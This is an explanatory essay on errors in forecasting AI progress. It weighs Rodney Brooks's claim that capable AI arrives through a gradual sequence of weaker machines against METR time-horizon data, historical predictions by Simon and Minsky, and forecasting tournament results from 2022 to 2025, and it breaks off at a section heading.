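# Common errors in forecasting AI, and whether capable systems arrive through a gradual sequence of machines

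## Brooks's argument about intermediate machines and the terms needed to test it

People have been forecasting what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and when, since the 1950s. Many of these forecasts have been badly wrong, some overestimating progress and others underestimating it. One long-running dispute is more about how machines far more capable than people would arrive than about when. They might follow a long series of slightly weaker machines, or they might appear with almost no precursors. This matters because people could practice on the weaker machines.

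The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a founder of iRobot, argued in September 2017 that advanced AI would arrive through a gradual sequence of machines. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) took the most frightening case, a superintelligence that wants to be rid of humanity, and described the machines that would come before it. The machines just before it would be somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent. Before those would come "the really grumpy machines", before them quite annoying ones, and before them arrogant, unpleasant ones. People would adjust both the machines and their surroundings along the way, and would have plenty of experience by the time anything dangerous appeared.

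Brooks was answering people who feared that very capable machines would not share human values, or that machines would come to hate humanity. In the comments on the essay, he wrote that he had noted six fundamental errors in a talk by the writer Sam Harris about losing control of AI, and that two of them partly inspired the essay. In a 2018 interview with Econlib, he also named the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the astronomer Martin Rees, and complained that none of them had worked in AI.

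Brooks used the name "Hollywood scenario" for the error of imagining a future in which one thing has changed and the rest of the world has not. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a newspaper printed on paper. In *Blade Runner*, the detective calls a robot that can pass for a woman from a coin-operated pay phone. Brooks exempted *The Terminator* because its robot comes back from the future and needs no build-up. In the interview, he compared the mistake to an inventor telling his wife that he has accidentally built a 747 in the backyard. The argument behind the joke is that a 747 needs an aircraft industry, which will have built many lesser planes first. The essay lists six other errors, most of which lead people to expect AI too soon.

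### Four claims in one argument

The reasoning is still in use. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis that breaks recent debates about AI risk into chains of inference, includes speakers who argue that developers will learn more at each stage and add guardrails as they go. Others in the same debates argue that without a sudden leap society has time to observe, debate and respond. Part of the appeal is that several claims travel together:

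1. Sequence: a series of weaker machines comes before any very capable one.
2. Exposure: people see those weaker machines and use them.
3. Adaptation: society adjusts at each step.
4. No surprise: very capable machines therefore do not come as a surprise.

All four are in Brooks, though he did not separate them. On adaptation, he went further in the interview than in the essay. He said "We won't let it go that way", a claim that people will steer the technology as well as get used to it. On surprise, he wrote in the original essay that the challenges will not be "as suddenly unexpected as many people think". The adaptation that MIT Technology Review published a month later drops the comparison and says they "will not be sudden and unexpected". The original wording is milder and much easier to defend, since nearly any real event would be less of a shock than the plot of a film.

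In Brooks's sequence, each earlier machine is less hostile as well as less intelligent than the next, so the bad character of one is a warning about the one that follows. This fits the fear of machines that hate people better than the fear of machines that merely pursue the wrong goal, since a machine of the second kind might have perfectly pleasant predecessors. Brooks also allowed for jumps. He called the success of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, "an isolated event" that nobody saw coming, and he expected that there could be more like it. Among later writers, the researcher Paul Christiano restated the sequence claim in economic terms, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, denies that weaker machines would give usable warning.

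### Forecasts and yardsticks

A timeline forecast is a prediction of when AI will reach a stated level. In his essay, Brooks mocks one such forecast, that AI will begin to improve itself without limit in 2029, and makes another. He wrote that real deployment of self-driving cars could well come four, five or six decades after 1987, when a German team's van first drove itself on a public freeway. That would be between 2027 and 2047. On January 1, 2018, he followed the essay with a list of dated predictions running to 2050, and he was still grading himself on them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2024 January 01* (Brooks, 2024).

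A capability forecast predicts what AI will be able to do by a chosen date. For example, on January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. Much of the evidence on gradual progress also measures AI ability by how long the tasks take a human.

The unit is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. Its original set had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. METR times skilled people on the tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same ones. Agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR can estimate the task length at which an agent should succeed half the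 time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is far shorter, about a quarter of the length according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours might thus have an 80% horizon of three hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper introducing the measure, acknowledges that the time people take to complete a task only roughly predicts whether an AI agent will succeed at it. The people METR timed also knew less about each task's background than an employee would, which may have lengthened the measured times.

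The rise in ability depends on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites an estimate that the largest training runs used about four times more compute each year between 2010 and 2024. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Effective compute combines these gains by multiplying them, and on these figures it grew around elevenfold a year.

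### Gradual in what sense

People who call AI progress gradual can mean that ability rises smoothly as models grow, that it rises smoothly over time, or that its effects on the world build up slowly. One of these can be true while another is false.

The DeepMind plan explicitly assumes that general ability will scale fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, but it makes no assumption about progress over calendar time because of a possible feedback loop. If AI systems learn to do AI research at an expert level, research effort could increase sharply. Ability would still rise smoothly with effort, but according to the plan, there is a significant chance of a "large discontinuous jump" relative to calendar time.

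Progress can also be fast without a jump. Suppose the best model today can do one-hour tasks and each new model doubles that length. After ten doublings the length is 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, yet no model was more than twice as good as the one before it. By most standards that is a gradual sequence. METR originally found that the time horizon doubled every seven months, and at that pace ten doublings would take 70 months, or nearly six years. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised 2026 figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would cut the total to about three years. If each doubling took a month, all ten would take ten months. The steps are the same in all three cases, but at a faster pace people have less time with each machine, and Brooks's argument depends on that time.

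The actual record looks a lot like the middle case. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, sets out METR's estimates model by model:

| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

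From top to bottom that is a factor of 1,440, or ten and a half doublings, in a little over three years.

A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes it as a leap that would leave the next best system years behind. In the arithmetic above, one release that went from one hour to 1,024 would be a discontinuity, because it would equal almost six years of seven-month doublings. Claude Opus 4.6 was not one, because METR's estimate for it was only double the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and one doubling equals seven months of progress at the old pace. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have equaled only about two years of progress.

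How big a step looks, however, depends on the scale used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying the human time by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for a machine. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take thirty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the early steps in the table were therefore probably smaller than they look.

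Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The statistician I. J. Good described one in 1959, in a passage the DeepMind plan quotes. He expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He also thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. This contradicts the sequence claim, which Brooks made nearly sixty years later. Other fast takeoffs are compatible with the sequence. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines fast and discontinuous takeoffs separately and points out that a takeoff can be fast while staying in line with earlier trends.

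Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that the speed of a takeoff is the rate at which the machines' intelligence changes, and that people may notice a different rate of change in the world. In late 2026, change in the world was lagging behind change in the machines' intelligence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the length of tasks AI could reliably handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that reluctance to use AI adds to the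 lag, citing a model that had managed some tasks of roughly sixteen hours.

Economic effects that lag behind ability can arrive abruptly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that economic measures of takeoff can diverge from measures based on ability if rapid gains accumulate inside laboratories before deployment. The economic effects would then be small until release and large afterward. This case is difficult for Brooks because his argument requires change to be gradual both over calendar time and in the world outside the laboratory, and a smooth curve of ability against compute does not by itself establish either.

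### How the sequence can hold and the rest fail

Exposure fails if the intermediate machines exist but most people never encounter them. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, a model that found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A larger gap lies between what companies have released and what they have built. METR worked with the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An earlier company document had given 1.7 times, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. Anthropic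 then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The intermediate machines therefore existed, but the public saw only the older ones. Even released models are becoming harder to assess. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of that title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

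Institutions can fail to adapt even when everyone sees the change happening, because they move more slowly than models improve. For example, a major manufacturer of the controllers that run most factories told Brooks that it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years. In the eighty months between one upgrade and the next, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would grow more than two-thousandfold. Factories may be able to tolerate that lag, but law is a harder case, since *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that liability restrains a company only if the legal framework can keep up with the technology.

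That leaves surprise, which Cotra's forecast illustrates. When she made it, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her central guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, METR's estimate for the newest model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her software forecasts felt "much too conservative", though she did not take the estimate literally, given the error bars. Cotra, who now works at METR, had followed the sequence model by model as part of her work, and nothing about the new model was strange to her, but it came sooner than she expected.

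## The view that AI predictions come too early

Cotra's guess looked too low within weeks, but the older complaint about AI forecasters is that they expect too much too soon. It draws on a few famous quotations from the field's first decades, a statistical study from 2012 and the rest of Brooks's essay. The quotations have mostly circulated without their context. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grantmaker, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the originals and found that some hold up better than others.

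### The famous quotations

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His better-known prediction is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite this from Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. That reading seems generous, because comparative advantage determines who does a job when both parties could do it, so Simon's qualification doesn't weaken his claim about what machines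 would be able to do. That claim was badly wrong, though his remark about rough surroundings, which the usual quotation leaves out, has proved much more accurate.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967, he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved by then. A generation of thirty years would have ended in 1997.

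The most extreme quotation is also the least reliable, and it should not count as a prediction of Minsky's. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky wrote a long denial at the time and later called the quotation "made up". The journalist, Brad Darrach, also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and described a Stanford robot as nearly fit to roam the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

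I. J. Good described the intelligence "explosion" in 1959, and in 1962 he guessed that it would come in 1978. By 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his earlier guess.

Chess was one reason for the optimism. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. A computer eventually beat the world champion without reaching that core.

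Some people doubted the optimists at the time. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long everyone would have to wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the day in a 1965 report that Muehlhauser judges largely correct, and AI researchers hardly answered it. Muehlhauser guesses that with forty hours of study he would have sided with the doubters, but admits he can't really know. There is reason to be cautious about that guess because, as *AI prediction case study 1* notes in its examination of the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference where the field got its name, people routinely overrate how obvious an outcome was beforehand.

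Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, and few people then promised human-level machines. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, while warning one another about inflated expectations. So the most embarrassing forecasts come from a few prominent people over less than twenty years.

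### Ninety-five dates and a spreadsheet column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to evaluate AI predictions using more than anecdotes. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for a machine with roughly human mental ability. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median answer of a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger machine, he used that date without adjusting it.

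Before presenting its data, the study gives reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, but someone predicting human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. The study also distinguishes grind, which is a large amount of known work, from insight, which requires a new idea. People can estimate roughly how long grind will take, even for something as creative as a video game, but they can't predict when someone will have an insight. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem still open at the time. Many forecasters had argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's speed or size. This assumes that only grind remained, and they often didn't defend the assumption.

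The predicted dates were scattered, and forecasts commonly differed by fifty years, but many placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, which is soon enough to make a forecaster's work relevant but late enough that the forecaster will retire before being proved wrong. Another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, had little support. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the range of times they gave for AI's arrival was distributed much like that of the rest. The most striking conclusion was that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts.

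That conclusion came from a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reported that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", and it marked 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala agreed that someone must have misread it. The label covered experts who gave a date on intuition alone, and apparently also laypeople who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who offered a model or an argument were counted as non-experts. Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were each counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert, while the AI theorist Marcus Hutter was not.

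Armstrong then compared the groups of forecasters that AI Impacts had sorted by field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human ability.

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The people most committed to building AGI expected it soonest. That could be because they know more, or because people who think AGI is centuries away do not go into AGI research. The table can't show which explanation is correct or whose predictions will turn out to be right.

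The other findings don't depend on the bad column. The dates are still scattered, the theory about forecasters' deaths still fails, and 34 of the 95 predictions still fall in one ten-year band. But that concentration is weaker evidence of excessive optimism than it looks. Muehlhauser examined an edited version of the data with 65 individual forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Someone who said "twenty years" in one of those interviews was predicting 2031 or 2032, which can't be proved wrong yet. Most of the 15 failed predictions were already decades old.

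### What working researchers expected in 1972

The one good source on what ordinary researchers thought in the early years is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which Michie (1973) published in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. It asked when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50. Michie wrote that such forecasts lacked an objective basis and offered the poll as a sample of opinion. He describes the method so briefly that, as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

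Grace (2015, *Michie and overoptimism*) thinks Michie's poll should change the usual view that early AI predictions were too optimistic. The median answer was fifty years, a longer wait than in almost every survey since. She counts 63 respondents in the poll, while the database that Armstrong and Sotala used has only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so if the poll and the famous quotations disagree, the quotations are the outliers. Public statements also tend to be more optimistic, and a scientist who expects nothing for fifty years has little reason to announce it. Armstrong's procedure made this bias worse by reducing the whole poll to one median date, with no more weight than Darrach's article.

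Still, no machine had the intelligence of an adult human by 2022, fifty years after 1972. The 42% who gave the most common answer were therefore not too early, but the other respondents were, some by decades. The options were coarse, so someone who expected it to take sixty years might have picked fifty, but the poll probably still shows mild optimism among researchers. It is also strong evidence against the idea that the whole profession thought like Simon.

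### Brooks's other six errors

Brooks attributed bad forecasts to habits of thought, and most of his examples come from outside AI. He was responding to a MarketWatch story about robots taking half of all jobs in ten to twenty years. The story seemed to claim that the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks said that no robots were doing that work in 2017.

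Brooks began with a saying of the futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military started putting up GPS satellites in 1978 to deliver munitions precisely. The program was nearly canceled repeatedly, and its first operational use was in 1991. GPS now synchronizes the power grid, guides farm planting and tracks people on parole, all uses its designers had not imagined. Self-driving cars have followed the first half of this pattern since 2017. Language models have not, and lately some forecasts of what AI can do with software have been too slow. But Amara's law doesn't define how long the short run is, and Brooks himself asked how long the long term is, so the law can fit nearly any record.

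Brooks illustrated his warning about magic by imagining Isaac Newton being handed an iPhone in the chapel of Trinity College. After being shown films and a copy of his own *Principia* on it, Newton would have no idea what the phone could not do. He might suppose that it ran forever or could turn lead into gold. Brooks complained that people argue about AGI in the same way, granting it unlimited power because nobody knows its limits. Some arguments about superintelligence still have this flaw, and events can do little to confirm or refute his criticism because it concerns reasoning. But the same ignorance can also lead people to underestimate a technology, since Newton could not have set a sensible lower limit on the phone's abilities either. In the same part of the essay, Brooks wrote that AGI research was mostly stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that were at least fifty years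 old, which was a poor guide to the next few years. He had just quoted Arthur C. Clarke's rule that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admitted that he should be wary of it.

The Frisbee photo illustrates the mistake of inferring competence from performance. If a person says that a picture shows people playing Frisbee in a park, one can assume that the person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labeling programs of 2017 had "no chance" with such questions. Today's chatbots can answer all of them, so the example is out of date as a description of AI, but the mistake is still common. When Brooks asked ChatGPT for help moving a compiler to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for library calls that did not exist. A person who wrote so fluently about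 Apple's libraries would have known which calls were real. More recently, Hong found that even the top-ranked models fell short of an employee's standard, which is another warning against inferring competence from performance.

A related error comes from what Minsky called suitcase words, which carry many meanings. "Learning" covers both picking up the tune of a song and finding one's way around a city, so people who hear that a machine has learned something imagine it learning as they would. Brooks wrote that machine learning needed special code, special data and a custom structure for every new kind of problem. That was a fair account in 2017 but no longer holds, since METR can run one model on its whole range of tasks without rebuilding it. Suitcase words can still mislead people, though. "Self-driving" used to mean that no human would intervene, but it now covers taxis that take instructions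 from remote staff. "Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could also use the road, but it now usually means an electric helicopter with no wheels.

For the error of extending exponential curves, Brooks used a table he had once shown to research sponsors. It gives the music storage that $400 would buy in an iPod:

| Year | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 |
| 2003 | 20 |
| 2004 | 40 |
| 2006 | 80 |
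| 2007 | 160 |

Carrying this forward to 2017, Brooks got 160,000 gigabytes. (He assumed a doubling every year, but his own figures show four doublings in five years, which would give about 41,000.) The best iPhone of 2017 had 256 gigabytes. Growth stopped once a device could hold anyone's music, apps and photos, because nobody had a reason to pay for more. Brooks thought that people were making the same mistake about AI performance. So far, this warning has proved the least accurate. METR's estimates of the time horizon doubled more than seven times between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the best model of February 2026, and the pace quickened during that period. A physical limit or a lack of buyers will eventually end that growth, but a forecaster who followed Brooks's advice in 2017 and expected an early stop would have been wrong for nine years. Brooks has also missed an exponential outside AI.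 His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches, 38% a year for eight years, among the things that had surprised him.

The last error is to expect quick deployment. Brooks's examples of slow deployment include the factory controllers, the B-52 bombers that the US Air Force still flew 55 years after the last one was built, and factory PCs running a version of Windows from 1990. Cars and robots have since followed the slow pattern he described. Chatbots were an exception, becoming widely used within months because they needed no new hardware in people's homes. Brooks had allowed for this in 2017, when he noted that a new copy of a piece of software costs almost nothing. The rapid spread of chatbots does not show how much they have changed the economy.

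### Brooks's own predictions

After the essay, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year, some are "by" a year, and a few are "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. In the January 2026 scorecard, he judged that they had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". In his latest scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he scored seven more ahead of time. He counted six as correct and admitted that the seventh, suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, had been too optimistic. That left 19 open, none due before 2030.

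The scorecard contains some of the best evidence that forecasts come too early. Brooks lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. None of the eighteen that had come due by the end of 2025 had come true. In 2018, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and people called him a pessimist. Electric cars' share of sales in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had also hoped that labs would by now have demonstrated a robot that could carry a package from a van to the inside of a front door, but he has seen nothing close.

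Michie explained in 1973 why physical tasks are hard for robots. He wrote that every person is a grandmaster at moving around and handling things, but has practiced for so long without noticing that the skill seems simple. He thought a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine than a trip to the moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Simon had made a similar point about rough surroundings, and robots in 2026 still struggle with stairs and doors.

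The scores still deserve some skepticism. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct whenever nothing happens, and Brooks now thinks that several of his dates were far too optimistic. He predicted that no US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo, Google's taxi company, had one in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not count it as a miss, because remote workers help the cars and the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers do. He has a category for such cases called "hemming and hawing". Yet in the summer of 2026, he decided that taxis with remote helpers would count toward a different prediction, about fifty cities. By that standard, the 2032 prediction has probably failed already.

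Brooks also scored himself generously on language models. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published on it by 2018. He marked this correct when ChatGPT took off, while admitting that he had no idea it would be language models. But language models are deep learning, and Brooks himself says they are built on the same kind of network with many more layers. The systems that arrived in 2023 used the existing approach on a much larger scale, and someone who thought that approach was nearly used up would not have expected them.

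Most of the list is about cars, robots and rockets, which companies have to manufacture, get permits for and make work in the real world. It shows that the industry's dates for physical machines were far too early. It contains much less evidence about software, where forecasts have recently been too late.

### Sudden steps and gradual arrival

Brooks's essay seems to contradict itself on whether progress can be sudden. He calls deep learning an isolated event and says other neglected ideas may bring "a rapid-step increase in the performance of many AI applications", though no law governs how often that will happen. He later argues that superintelligence cannot take the world by surprise, because weaker machines will come first. If one neglected idea can improve many applications at once, it is hard to see why another couldn't carry a machine past human level.

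One answer is that progress can be gradual overall even if each advance is abrupt, because each advance is small compared with the whole distance. In 2012, deep learning let neural networks overtake older programs at labeling images, but five years later the image-labeling programs still had no information about what Frisbees are. However, Brooks gives no reason why a single advance could not be very large, so this answer works only if one already accepts his conclusion.

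A better answer is that the two passages are about different things. On this reading, the isolated events are jumps in what a laboratory can demonstrate, and the gradual part is the arrival of machines in ordinary life. Brooks has since supplied this distinction in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), which separates research, hype, deployment and economic change. A research idea takes ten to twenty years or more to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Then there is often a gold rush, with major improvements every six months or so, when "it feels like the ground is shaking under us". Large-scale deployment takes twenty years or more, even for most software, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. The 2017 wording is consistent with this reading, since Brooks wrote that the world would "come to be populated by" other intelligences and went straight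 on to the slowness of deployment.

This removes the contradiction, but it makes the argument about superintelligence depend on slow deployment. A system that could do serious harm from inside one laboratory could do it before anyone deployed the system. The argument also depends on long gaps between the isolated events. About ten years separated the breakthrough in image labeling from ChatGPT, which gave people some time to adjust. Brooks says no law governs the interval, and two such events a year apart would leave people very little time with the machines in between.

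## The view that forecasters underestimate AI progress

Since 2022, several groups have asked experts and practiced forecasters for numerical predictions about language models, with set deadlines. Unlike cars and robots, the models have usually beaten the forecasts, sometimes years before the deadline. These forecasts are better evidence than the quotations from Simon and Minsky because the sample includes everyone who took part, though they cover only about four years.

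### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The rules rewarded accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

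By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of these were about benchmark scores: MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

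| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecaster who gives 25% to each of many events should see about a quarter of them happen, so a low probability for something that happened is not in itself a mistake. Here, though, all four events happened. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures would put it at 1 in 500. Neither estimate is very credible, because the same kind of model produced all four results, and anyone who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about the rest. If instead the least likely result, the Olympiad gold, guaranteed the others, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold. That was 2.3% for the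 superforecasters, which would be a bad miss, and 8.6% for the experts, which would be a fairly ordinary one.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants were no more accurate than two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median was no more accurate than extending the trend.

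The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The participants expected too much of physical equipment, as the car executives on Brooks's list did, and too little of software, so they did not have a general habit of doubting new technology.

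### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, which runs a monthly newsletter on AI, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Most were fairly new to the field. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Cotra took part and came third. If any group was going to avoid underestimating AI, it should have been this one. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts on five benchmarks with the results:

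| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs and requests | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

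These forecasts were good, except for one large miss on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast looked bold at the time, but AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported that by the spring OpenAI's small o4-mini model could already beat the median human expert if given 32 hours.

The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than its overall median of 40% suggests. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24%, where the previous best had been 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was lower than the score o3 had already reached in 2024. People who answered afterward were about ten points too high. The overall median combines the first group, which was much too low, with the second, which was somewhat too high. Epoch's own analyst also guessed too high, writing in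 May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

Revenue was harder to forecast. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (their current pace extended over a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, when the true figure was nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

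Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain it. The actual share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, but only 57.7% for revenue. So these forecasters judged their uncertainty reasonably well on benchmarks but were overconfident about revenue. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than the others, though the difference could easily be chance.

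### The expert panel

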